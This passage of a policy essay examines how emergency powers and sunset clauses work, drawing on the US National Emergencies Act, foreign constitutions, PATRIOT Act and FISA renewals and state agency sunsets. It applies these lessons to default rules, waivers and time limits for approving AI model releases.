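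Legislatures can also act quickly. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some members climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members were present, and all of them voted to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift it when a majority of all members demands it, and Yoon did so before dawn.

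The argument for deference also rests on the assumption that there is an emergency, so it is little help in deciding whether one exists. An executive who gains powers by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and Diamond (2026) applies his warning to recent presidents in *One Emergency After Another*.

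Hamilton's argument is convincing for the first hours and days. After a month, overseers have had time to meet and ask questions, and the executive is no longer the only one who can act in time. The need for speed therefore supports letting an executive declare an emergency alone much more strongly than it supports letting the same person renew it.

### The National Emergencies Act

American law lets the president both declare an emergency and end it. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee discovered four old emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. The committee also found more than 470 emergency powers in federal law. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set up a procedure for new ones.

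The US National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The president declares one by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it, and has to name the legal powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). A declaration makes more than 120 dormant powers available, though presidents had never used nearly 70% of them, according to Good Authority's *How Congress Is Pushing Back Against Trump's Unprecedented Use of Emergency Powers*.

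Congress was supposed to be able to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision, it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The one-year limit on emergencies still applies, but the president, whom it was meant to restrain, can extend an emergency with a short notice.

A 1977 House report described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, about 50 of them still in force. Fifteen of those date from before 2010. The oldest, from November 1979, was Jimmy Carter's response to Iran's seizure of American hostages, whom Iran released in January 1981. The number in force has risen quickly from 30 in February 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service count reported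 in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019).

Most of these emergencies were declared so that presidents could impose sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets presidents sanction foreign governments, criminals and terrorists, but only after declaring an emergency. Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy* counted 30 such programs among the 33 emergencies in force in 2019, and called most of them fairly uncontroversial. Many are sensible policies, but it is hard to call them emergencies after ten or twenty years.

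Donald Trump has used declarations more freely at home. Diamond counted emergency orders that did not rely on the sanctions law and found that Trump issued roughly as many in the first year of his second term as any recent president had in a whole presidency. One was an energy emergency, which agencies used to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration was blocking wind farms. Trump renewed it in January 2026 without adding any explanation. Diamond works for a center that develops environmental law, so he is not a neutral observer of energy policy, but the lack of explanation is on the public record.

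Renewing an emergency takes very little effort. A single notice on January 12, 2026 extended five emergencies over the southern border and drug cartels, according to AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended a 2018 emergency over foreign interference in elections for another year, on the ground that it "continues to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat".

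An emergency can also lapse because no one renews it. Trump declared one over foreign equipment in the power grid in May 2020. Joe Biden suspended the order for 90 days the following January, and no president seems to have formally renewed or ended the emergency. In August 2026, Trump declared another emergency over the grid in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

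### Reviews that Congress skipped

The Act also requires each house of Congress, every six months, to "meet to consider a vote" on ending each emergency, according to the text on GovInfo. With about 50 emergencies in force, that would mean about 100 reviews a year in each house. For decades Congress held almost none, and the emergencies continued. Congress faced no consequence for skipping the reviews, and members had little to gain from voting on matters such as sanctions against Belarus.

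Individual members can still force a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) describes fast-track rules meant to let a simple majority bring a resolution to a final vote in each house. In February 2019, after Congress had refused Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared an emergency that let him redirect military construction funds. Under the fast-track rules, the House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Both houses passed a second resolution in September, which he also vetoed. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office, and Trump restored it on the first day of his second term.

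The Brennan Center's list includes only one emergency that Congress ended by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency. Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had already planned to end the emergency himself.

In 2025 the House majority avoided voting on whether to end two emergencies. Under the fast-track rules, a committee has 15 calendar days to act on a resolution. In March, when Democrats wanted a vote on the emergencies behind Trump's new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, the House adopted a rule that the rest of that year's session would not count toward the 15 days. The Senate voted to end the Canadian emergency in April, but the House did not do so until February 2026, after the rule had expired.

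### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the sanctions law does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to tax imports (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court decided what a president may do in an emergency, but it did not decide whether trade deficits that have lasted for decades are one. Lower courts have often refused to answer such questions too. A former government lawyer wrote in Just Security that national security lawyers in government conventionally see the president's power to declare an emergency as more or less unbounded.

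The ruling ended tariffs that Congress had failed to stop, but only after the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, or more than $200 billion, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The Court gave no guidance on refunds. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In March Trump renewed the trade emergency for another year, although it no longer supported the tariffs he had declared it for.

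Courts are better at enforcing the limits of a power than at judging whether a crisis is real. A rule for urgent decisions should therefore list what an emergency permits, so that a judge or outside reviewer has specific limits to enforce.

### Emergencies that end unless someone renews them

Other governments have made emergencies expire unless someone other than the executive agrees to continue them.

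| System | Who starts the emergency | First limit | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice, names someone else as dictator | Six months | By custom, no extension |
| US federal government | The president | One year | A notice from the president |
| South Africa, section 37 of the constitution | The president | 21 days | A majority of the National Assembly's members the first time, then 60%, for up to three months each time |
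| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers, who issue emergency regulations | Seven days after they put the regulations before Parliament | Approval by both houses; the regulations end after 30 days, but ministers can issue new ones |
| Wisconsin | The governor | 60 days | A joint resolution of the legislature, without the governor's signature |

The Roman rule lasted about three hundred years. A dictator could not appoint himself, and the consul who named him gave up some of his own authority and had a reason to want it back. Many dictators resigned as soon as they finished their task. The ordinary office fell out of use after 202 BC. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, he had an army in Rome and no time limit. For centuries the rule had kept ambitious men from extending an emergency they had started, but it couldn't stop a general who already controlled the city.

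Having one person declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers is useful only if the first can refuse. In June 1975, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, needed the president's signature to declare an emergency. He signed late at night, and her cabinet learned of it the next morning. The emergency lasted 21 months, during which her government jailed opponents and censored newspapers. Under a 1978 constitutional amendment, the president can declare an emergency only after receiving the cabinet's decision in writing. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss would be in much the same position as India's president was in 1975.

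South Africa's rule is stricter than most. The Assembly has to debate an extension in public, and courts can rule on whether the declaration was valid. But for COVID-19, the government instead used a 2002 law to declare a "state of disaster", which a minister could extend a month at a time without a vote. The state of disaster lasted about two years. British ministers also avoided their emergency law, and imposed the first lockdown under a public health act. The regulations took effect on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May 4.

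Both governments had respectable reasons. South Africa's constitution reserves section 37 for threats to the life of the nation, and Britain's 2004 act is only for when other laws aren't enough. But a strict procedure restrains nobody if a looser one authorizes the same action. A company with strict rules for releases and loose ones for "previews" will launch many of its products as previews.

### Declaring the same emergency again

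Governor Tony Evers avoided Wisconsin's 60-day limit on emergencies in a different way, by declaring new ones instead of asking the legislature to extend them. He declared an emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and it expired in May. He declared another in July and more in the following months. When the legislature revoked one in February 2021, he issued a new one the same day.

In *Fabick v. Evers*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that Evers could not restart the limit this way. After 60 days, he needed the legislature's approval to keep using emergency powers for the same problem. Evers had argued that each declaration responded to new conditions, such as a surge in cases, and the dissenting judges agreed. The argument was not frivolous, because the epidemic did change. But it would have let a governor renew a 60-day power for as long as a virus kept circulating, and presidents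 have used the same reasoning to defend "intermittent hostilities".

In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The governor also can't declare a new emergency on substantially similar facts without the legislature's approval, though lawyers can still dispute what counts as similar.

This kind of limit also needs overseers who will take part in the decision. If a legislature refuses to extend an emergency because it dislikes the governor, people who need help may suffer. Michigan's legislature refused to extend its COVID-19 emergency in April 2020, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under an older law with no time limit until the state's supreme court struck that law down in October. People's opinions of her policies strongly influence whether they see this as successful oversight or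 a dangerous interruption.

### Making each renewal harder

Even a legislature that votes on every extension may approve them out of habit. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that renewals should need increasing support. The president could act alone for a week or so while Congress met. After that, a majority could approve the emergency for two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next extension 70%, and every later one 80%.

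A government can almost always win the first vote after an attack, when people are frightened and the facts are unclear. Ackerman's scale allows for this, then gives a skeptical minority more power as fear fades and information improves. South Africa's increase in the required vote from a majority to 60% is a milder version of the same idea.

France's recent history shows how the scale might have worked. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency. It extended it again by 212 to 31 in February 2016 and by 46 to 20 in May. Under Ackerman's scale, the May extension would have needed 70% of the vote. It got 69.7%, one vote short, so the emergency would have ended. After a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice on July 14, the Assembly approved a further extension by 489 to 26, which would have met the threshold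 at any level of the scale.

Only 66 of the Assembly's 577 members voted for or against in May. Ackerman's percentages would be a weak check if a few dozen loyal members could meet them when attendance is low. South Africa avoids this by calculating the required share from all members rather than those present.

Rising majorities could also end emergency powers that are still needed. Once renewal requires 80%, 21 senators could take those powers from a government fighting a long war, or demand favors for not doing so. Ackerman answers that Congress should deal with lasting problems through ordinary laws, which need only ordinary majorities. France eventually did this, and by the time its emergency ended in November 2017, a new law had made weaker forms of several emergency powers permanent. Rising majorities can't stop a legislature from keeping emergency powers in this way.

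### Counting the votes under each default

The table shows how many votes the supporters of an emergency need to keep it going, assuming every member of Congress votes and the vice president sides with the president.

| Rule | Senate (100 members) | | House (435 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unless Congress overrides a veto | 34 | or | 146 |
| Continues unless both houses vote to end it, with no veto | 50 | or | 218 |
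| Ends unless both houses approve it | 50, plus the vice president | and | 218 |
| Ends unless 60% approve | 60 | and | 261 |
| Ends unless 80% approve | 80 | and | 348 |

Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can block an override. Under the present rule, an emergency's supporters can therefore lose badly in one house and still win. If emergencies ended automatically unless Congress renewed them, supporters would need to win in both houses, which matters as much as the change in the number of votes required.

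In the first 2019 votes on the border wall, Trump's side had 41 senators and 182 representatives, easily enough to sustain a veto under the existing rule but far too few to approve the emergency. If the emergency had needed approval within 30 days, the same votes would have ended it in March 2019 instead of January 2021. Some members might have voted differently under that rule, because voting against a president is easier when everyone expects a veto, and a president who needed approval would have bargained for it.

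The default also determines what happens when Congress does not vote, which is usually the case, since Congress has considered only a handful of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list. Under the present rule, the president can keep an emergency going while Congress ignores it, but if emergencies expired automatically, the president would need to get Congress's attention to extend one.

Automatic expiry is fair only if legislators are guaranteed a vote on extending the emergency. Ending Senate debate normally takes 60 votes, so without special rules, 41 senators could make the declaration of a real emergency expire by blocking the vote to extend it. Niskanen Center's *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* treats a fast-track vote on extension as an integral part of the reform.

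### Bills to reverse the default

The best-known proposal is the ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced by Senator Mike Lee in 2019. Under the bill, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would need new approval each year. A Senate committee passed the bill in 2019 and a House committee unanimously passed a version in 2024, but neither reached a final vote. Representatives Chip Roy and Steve Cohen reintroduced it on August 20, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to committee. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

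Other designs differ mainly in their time limits. A bill by Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden would let an emergency last only 72 hours before approval and 90 days after it, according to Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations*. A 2025 House bill would add a five-year limit, according to Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). In November 2026, law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver called for short limits, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

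Sanctions are the hardest problem for these reformers. Lawfare's *Emergency Powers Reform Advances* warns that asking Congress to approve dozens of sanctions programs every year would be "a very heavy lift". The ARTICLE ONE Act that Lee proposed therefore exempted emergencies that rely only on the sanctions law, though it banned using that law for tariffs. The exemption is practical, but it leaves most emergencies out of the reform. The Cato Institute suggested including sanctions but having Congress vote on them yearly instead of every 90 days. Congress could also renew the routine programs in a single vote, if any group of members could insist on a separate vote on a program they opposed.

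Any of these bills would reduce the president's power, so he would probably veto it. Changing the old default would then take the same two-thirds majorities as ending an emergency. For this reason, Diamond expects no reform by Congress under Trump. By contrast, the people writing a new AI procedure can choose the default before anyone depends on it.

### What happened in other countries

In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared natural disasters across many countries to see whether stronger executives handle emergencies better. They chose natural disasters because a government can't invent an earthquake and its severity can be measured. They scored constitutions by how much power an emergency gives the executive and how easily the executive can declare one. For disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive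 more emergency power. Where declaring an emergency was easier, human rights suffered more afterward. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

That result would surprise anyone who expects concentrated power to save lives, but it doesn't show that the constitutions caused the deaths. Countries with a history of coups or weak public services may write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions and also have worse hospitals. Statistical controls, such as those for income and type of government, account only for differences that researchers can measure.

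Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. If the risk in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would be 7% in a year with an emergency. States of emergency may not cause all of this increase, because leaders who want to weaken democracy are also more likely to declare emergencies, and the wars and unrest behind many declarations can damage a democracy on their own.

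COVID-19 reached nearly every country at about the same time, which let researchers compare how governments handled the same threat. Amanda Edgell and colleagues, in *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), tracked 144 countries during 2020 and found no sign that governments which violated democratic standards had fewer deaths. This finding is fairly convincing because secretive governments probably undercounted their dead, which would have made them look better. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries for *The Bound Executive* (2021) and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders in many of them. They took this as evidence against the view that emergencies leave executives unchecked.

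These studies offer little evidence that Posner and Vermeule's approach produces better results. They also don't establish that approval votes make countries safer, and none tested Ackerman's rising majorities. The pandemic evidence deserves the most weight because governments faced a similar threat and extra power brought no visible advantage.

### Release unless stopped, or hold unless approved

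AI companies and governments both have to choose between two default rules. Under "release unless stopped", managers can go ahead unless the overseers object in time, while "hold unless approved" requires them to wait for approval. OpenAI follows the first rule, since a release goes ahead unless its safety committee halts it.

Suppose a board has nine directors and needs five votes to do anything. Three favor a release, two oppose it, and four haven't had time to read the test results. The release goes ahead if the board has to vote to stop it, but waits if the board has to vote to approve it. The four undecided directors determine the outcome in both cases, and managers have a lot of influence over how many there are. Sending the results the night before the meeting helps managers under the first rule but delays their own launch under the second.

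A hold lets directors block a product by never meeting, so the board should have to vote by a fixed date, with the directors' names on the record. A director who thinks a model is unsafe should have to say so instead of relying on delay to block it.

The right default also depends on how easily the company can undo the decision. "Release unless stopped" is reasonable for giving a hosted model to twenty security teams. Publishing weights should need approval, because a mistaken hold delays release by only a few weeks. A general release of a hosted model falls in between, but the trouble over Fable suggests treating it more like published weights once millions of people will depend on the model.

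Governments that claim urgency to shut a model down should face a time limit. The export controls on Fable and Mythos had no end date. An order that expired after seven days would still have let officials act that Friday, but to renew it they would have had to give Anthropic written reasons and get the agreement of an official outside the Commerce Department. The controls lasted 18 days, so officials would have had to do this twice.

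### Who should certify that a deployment is urgent

The chief executive is a poor choice to grant an emergency waiver because, despite having the best information, he must also think about the launch date, customers and competitors. The company's head of safety would be better, provided that the chief executive can't dismiss or overrule that person. The board is more independent, but it depends on managers for its facts and may take days to assemble.

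A government agency can check some claims that a board can't. If a company says hospitals need its model to find a flaw that hackers are exploiting, a national cybersecurity agency may already know whether the attacks are happening. But governments have their own reasons to hurry, such as staying ahead of China, and their own disputes with companies. So the officials who certify the emergency should not be the ones who negotiate with the company over its releases or who want the model for their own department.

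The Roman separation is a good starting point. Managers would apply for the waiver, and someone who gains nothing from the release would certify two facts: that a named group faces serious harm before the hold ends, and that the model would reach that group in time to help. Both claims are narrower than "this is an emergency", and an outsider could check them in a day. The certifier would sign the decision, which preserves Hamilton's point that people should know whom to blame.

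The waiver should cover only the people who need the model, so a certificate for 40 hospitals would not authorize a public launch. The certificate might last seven days. Access would then end unless the board voted to continue it, and managers could not obtain a second certificate on the same facts. On a nine-member board, Ackerman's scale would require five votes for the first renewal, then six, seven and eight for the next three. The ordinary review should have finished by then, and if it hasn't, the company can ask for more reviewers.

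Someone also has to be available to certify an emergency at night and on weekends. If nobody can do so until Monday, managers will go around the procedure, and many people will think they were right to. The company could name two deputies in advance for the person who certifies emergencies. If none of the three responds within a few hours, managers could make a very small release to defenders already on an approved list. They would have to report the release at once, and access would end the next day unless one of the three had signed off.

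## Making permission expire unless it is renewed

A seven-day emergency certificate is a very short sunset provision. Legislatures more often use sunsets of several years, and they attach them to ordinary powers as well as emergency ones. In the apartment building, the manager has to organize a vote to keep his authority past December 31, so residents who think he cuts down too many trees don't have to organize one to remove it. But he has known the date all year, and if he arranges for a large tree to be half cut down that day, the residents will probably renew his authority without much discussion.

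### What an expiry date changes

A temporary law can have the same wording as a permanent one, except that it lapses unless legislators renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) explains why this difference matters. To pass a law, its supporters have to get it through both chambers and past the president, and opponents can stop it at any of those points. Once a permanent law has passed, the same obstacles protect it from repeal, but supporters of a temporary law have to overcome them again whenever it expires.

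In *The Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for no more than two years at a time, because legislators would have to debate the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, and the opposition would get a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A legislature may give a renewal less scrutiny than it gave the original law, and it could repeal a clearly bad law without waiting for a sunset.

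The more confident insiders are of renewal, the less a sunset clause restrains them. Suppose a power is worth one unit a year to them, and they value each year 5% less than the one before. A permanent power is then worth 20 units today, and a two-year power with no prospect of renewal is worth about 2. If they expect a 90% chance of renewal every two years, the two-year power is worth about 10 units, and at 99% it is worth about 18. Insiders who are nearly certain of renewal therefore have little reason to behave differently than they would if the power were permanent.

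Supporters of counterterrorism powers have often shifted the burden of proof back onto their opponents. Donohue (2017), in *Transplantation*, argues that legislators who want to let such a power lapse must in practice show that the threat no longer exists, which nobody can show about terrorism.

### Renewing the PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them twice, then in March 2006 made 14 permanent and set the other two to expire in 2009. One of those two, Section 215, let the government demand business records for terrorism and spying investigations.

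In the 2006 renewal, Congress made it easier for companies to challenge some of the government's demands and ordered audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2007 the auditors found that the FBI had repeatedly misused its power to demand records without a judge's approval. But Congress had already made most of the temporary provisions permanent in the 2006 law, so it got the evidence after it had given up its best opportunity to use it.

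From 2006, a secret court interpreted Section 215 as allowing the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended Section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. Before the last of those votes, the administration wrote a document explaining the program for members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Many members therefore renewed a power without knowing what the government was using it for.

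The next deadline, in June 2015, came two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program and a few weeks after a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize it. Congress let the section lapse for about two days, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the sunset with forcing Congress to settle an argument that might otherwise have dragged on. That is probably right, but four earlier extensions of the same power had changed nothing. An expiry date gives overseers an occasion to use new evidence, but someone else usually has to supply it.

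Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not revive it. Each house had passed a renewal, but Donald Trump threatened a veto and House leaders canceled the final vote. The law went back to an older version that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. Investigators could still use the broader power in cases that had begun before the lapse, and the National Security Agency had already shut down its phone records program. Congress never decided to end Section 215, but few people in government missed it enough to keep fighting to renew it.

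### The Section 702 deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters far more to the agencies. Since 2008 it has let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on it (Michigan Public, 2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for those messages.

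| Expiry date | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it for five years, with a day to spare | None |
| December 31, 2017 | Extended it for under three weeks, then renewed it for six years | A warrant rule for a narrow group of FBI searches |
| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 2024, then renewed it for two years | Many new limits on searches, but no general warrant rule |
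| April 20, 2026 | Extended it to April 30, then to June 12, then let it lapse | None |

The Senate took up the 2012 renewal in the last days of December. Supporters of the bill warned that any amendment would send it back to the House and risk a lapse, and the Senate rejected every amendment. The law had not required Congress to wait that long. Congressional leaders controlled the schedule, and their decision to leave the bill until the end of the year let supporters use the deadline as an argument against changing it.

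Congress took the 2024 renewal of Section 702 more seriously. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes to the law, and a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. But as the next expiry date approached, supporters and critics could not agree on what the figures about the law's use showed. Congress had arranged to revisit the law after two years without deciding how to judge whether the changes had worked.

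In April 2026 House leaders lost votes on a five-year FISA renewal and on the 18-month renewal Trump wanted (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026), and the House passed a short extension overnight. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with some new limits (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate didn't accept that bill, and a six-week extension followed. On June 11 the House failed to pass another extension (Roll Call, 2026) and left for a recess.

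The immediate cause was a standoff over an appointment, which had little to do with surveillance. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a political ally who ran the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), EPIC, which campaigns for privacy reforms, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on them. The two explanations are compatible, since a law with firmer support on privacy grounds might have survived the quarrel over Pulte.

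The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in effect continue until they expire, and the court had approved a new set in March, for a year. Those orders run until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies probably can't refuse to cooperate in the meantime. Yahoo tried after an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply (Brennan Center, 2026).

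This grace period weakens the sunset, because the agencies lose almost nothing for nine months. It also takes away their argument that Congress must pass whatever bill is available that night. Congress could have spent the summer negotiating without endangering any intelligence, a better position than it had in December 2012. By late November it still hadn't passed anything, and supporters were considering attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress took over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that by early 2027 it would be "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), which he saw as a reason to hurry. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

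Insiders may also look for another source of authority, and a sunset does little if the executive can claim the same power elsewhere. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

### Two wars and an independent prosecutor

In 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 it authorized force against Iraq. Neither law had an end date. The 2001 authorization is still in force, and presidents have used it against groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, which did not exist when Congress passed it.

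The Iraq authorization had no expiry date, so it remained law after American troops left in 2011. The Trump administration cited it in January 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The House voted to repeal it in 2021, by 268 to 161, and the Senate voted to repeal it in 2023, by 66 to 30. But the Senate didn't pass the House's bill before that Congress ended, and the next House didn't take up the Senate's. Congress finally repealed the law in December 2025, as part of the defense bill. With a sunset clause, the authorization's supporters would have needed a majority in both houses to keep it.

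Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* counts ten earlier authorizations of force with end dates, almost a third of the total. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that sunsets would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorization over time and eliminated the 2002 Iraq authorization. The argument is convincing for Iraq but less so for the 2001 authorization, because the administration would have warned of disaster at every deadline, and Congress repeatedly renewed Section 215 under that kind of pressure.

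The independent counsel law expired under a sunset clause after both parties had come to dislike it. Congress passed the law in 1978, after Watergate, to provide prosecutors who could investigate senior officials, and gave it a five-year life. It lapsed in 1992, when Republicans were angry about the Iran-Contra prosecutions, and Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats were angry about Kenneth Starr's investigation of Bill Clinton, and Starr himself advised Congress not to renew the law. It expired that June. The attorney general could still appoint a special counsel under the Justice Department's own rules, so officials could still be investigated. Investigations already open continued, one of them until 2006.

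Jason Oh argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that whether a temporary law is renewed depends less on the law itself than on what replaces it if it lapses, and on whether key legislators can accept that replacement. This explanation fits the independent counsel and Section 215 quite well. It also suggests that people who design a sunset should spend as much time on the fallback as on the expiry date.

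### How often anything expires

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, although many people assume that legislatures nearly always renew such laws. This is the best evidence that sunset clauses can bring laws to an end. But many temporary laws deal with problems that go away by themselves, so an overall rate doesn't show what happens when a powerful agency wants to keep its authority. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all laws in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth, but Bar-Siman-Tov found little sign that legislators were using them as experiments to learn from, which is one of the main arguments for having them.

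Texas has applied sunsets to whole agencies since 1977. Most agencies come up for review about every 12 years and close unless the legislature votes to continue them. In roughly 500 reviews up to the early 2020s, the legislature abolished about 40 agencies outright, abolished about 50 more and moved their work elsewhere, and continued around four-fifths. The reviews have had a larger effect on the agencies that survived. A permanent staff studies each agency well before its deadline, a commission made up mostly of legislators recommends changes, and the legislature has adopted most of those recommendations in recent decades.

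Other states were quicker to copy the expiry dates than to fund the staff. By 1981, 36 states had sunset laws, but Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a third of them had repealed or suspended theirs. Gersen reports that the reviews were expensive for agencies and legislators and seemed to bring few benefits. He also cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought states had mostly abolished trivial rules they would have repealed anyway.

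### Whether sunsets help bad laws pass

Gersen still thinks temporary laws are a good response to newly recognized risks, because the first decision is likely to be wrong and legislators will know more later. But the law professor Rebecca Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. John Finn's 2010 study of antiterrorism laws found that legislatures often extended them without further deliberation, and that when a law did end, it was usually because of outside political factors and not the sunset.

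Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunsets do harm. Legislators who are worried about a harsh bill insist on an expiry date, then feel reassured enough to vote for it. If they later renew the law without much thought, the sunset has helped to create a permanent law that might never have passed without one.

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, tested both halves of this argument on about 2,000 Israelis. They asked whether security services should be allowed to use physical force in interrogations. When the policy was presented as new, 59.2% approved it. When people read that it was already in effect and about to expire, 74.8% wanted to extend it, although they had learned nothing about whether it worked. Support was almost as high for a policy that had lasted six months as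 for one that had lasted five years.

The evidence is weaker that a sunset makes people more willing to approve a new policy. People who saw only a temporary version were no more likely to accept it than people who saw only a permanent one. But when people could choose, 43.8% picked a temporary version, 17.5% picked a permanent one, and 38.7% rejected the policy. In two of the experiments, about 11% of people who had refused the policy changed their minds when offered a shorter-lasting version.

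The participants were not legislators, and they answered a questionnaire about one policy in one country. Still, the finding about extensions matches what happened to Section 215 before 2013. Berman's argument is strongest when overseers would have rejected a permanent power. If they would have approved it anyway, as Congress probably would have in October 2001, they lose very little by adding a sunset and gain another chance to object.

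### Taking the pressure out of the deadline

A deadline gives bargaining power to whichever side minds a lapse less, and that isn't always the overseers. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held up a bill to keep the state medical board and several other agencies from expiring. He wanted a special session to pass an unrelated law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies but did not pass the bathroom law.

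Early review is the most obvious remedy. In Texas, it gives legislators facts and specific proposals while there is time to use them, but it can't stop someone from delaying the final vote. It works better if insiders lose something when they are late. For example, if managers don't submit their evidence three months before a permission expires, a rule could bar overseers from extending it by more than 30 days.

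Short extensions have a mixed record. The four-month extension of Section 702 in 2023 led to a law with many changes, while the ten-day extension in April 2026 led to another extension. Ten days is too short to investigate anything. An extension is more useful if it is long enough for a specific task, such as finishing an audit, and if insiders can't use the extra time to expand what they are doing.

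When overseers can vote on each power separately, they can keep the ones that work and end the others. The temporary provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them, but members could only keep or reject them all together. By the first vote, in September 2020, prosecutors had found that every charge they had reviewed under the act's power to detain possibly infectious people was wrong. A member who wanted to remove that power would also have had to end the rules that let courts hold hearings by video. The Commons debated for 90 minutes and renewed everything by 330 to 24. Ministers dropped the detention power themselves late in 2021, and most of the remaining temporary provisions expired in March 2022.

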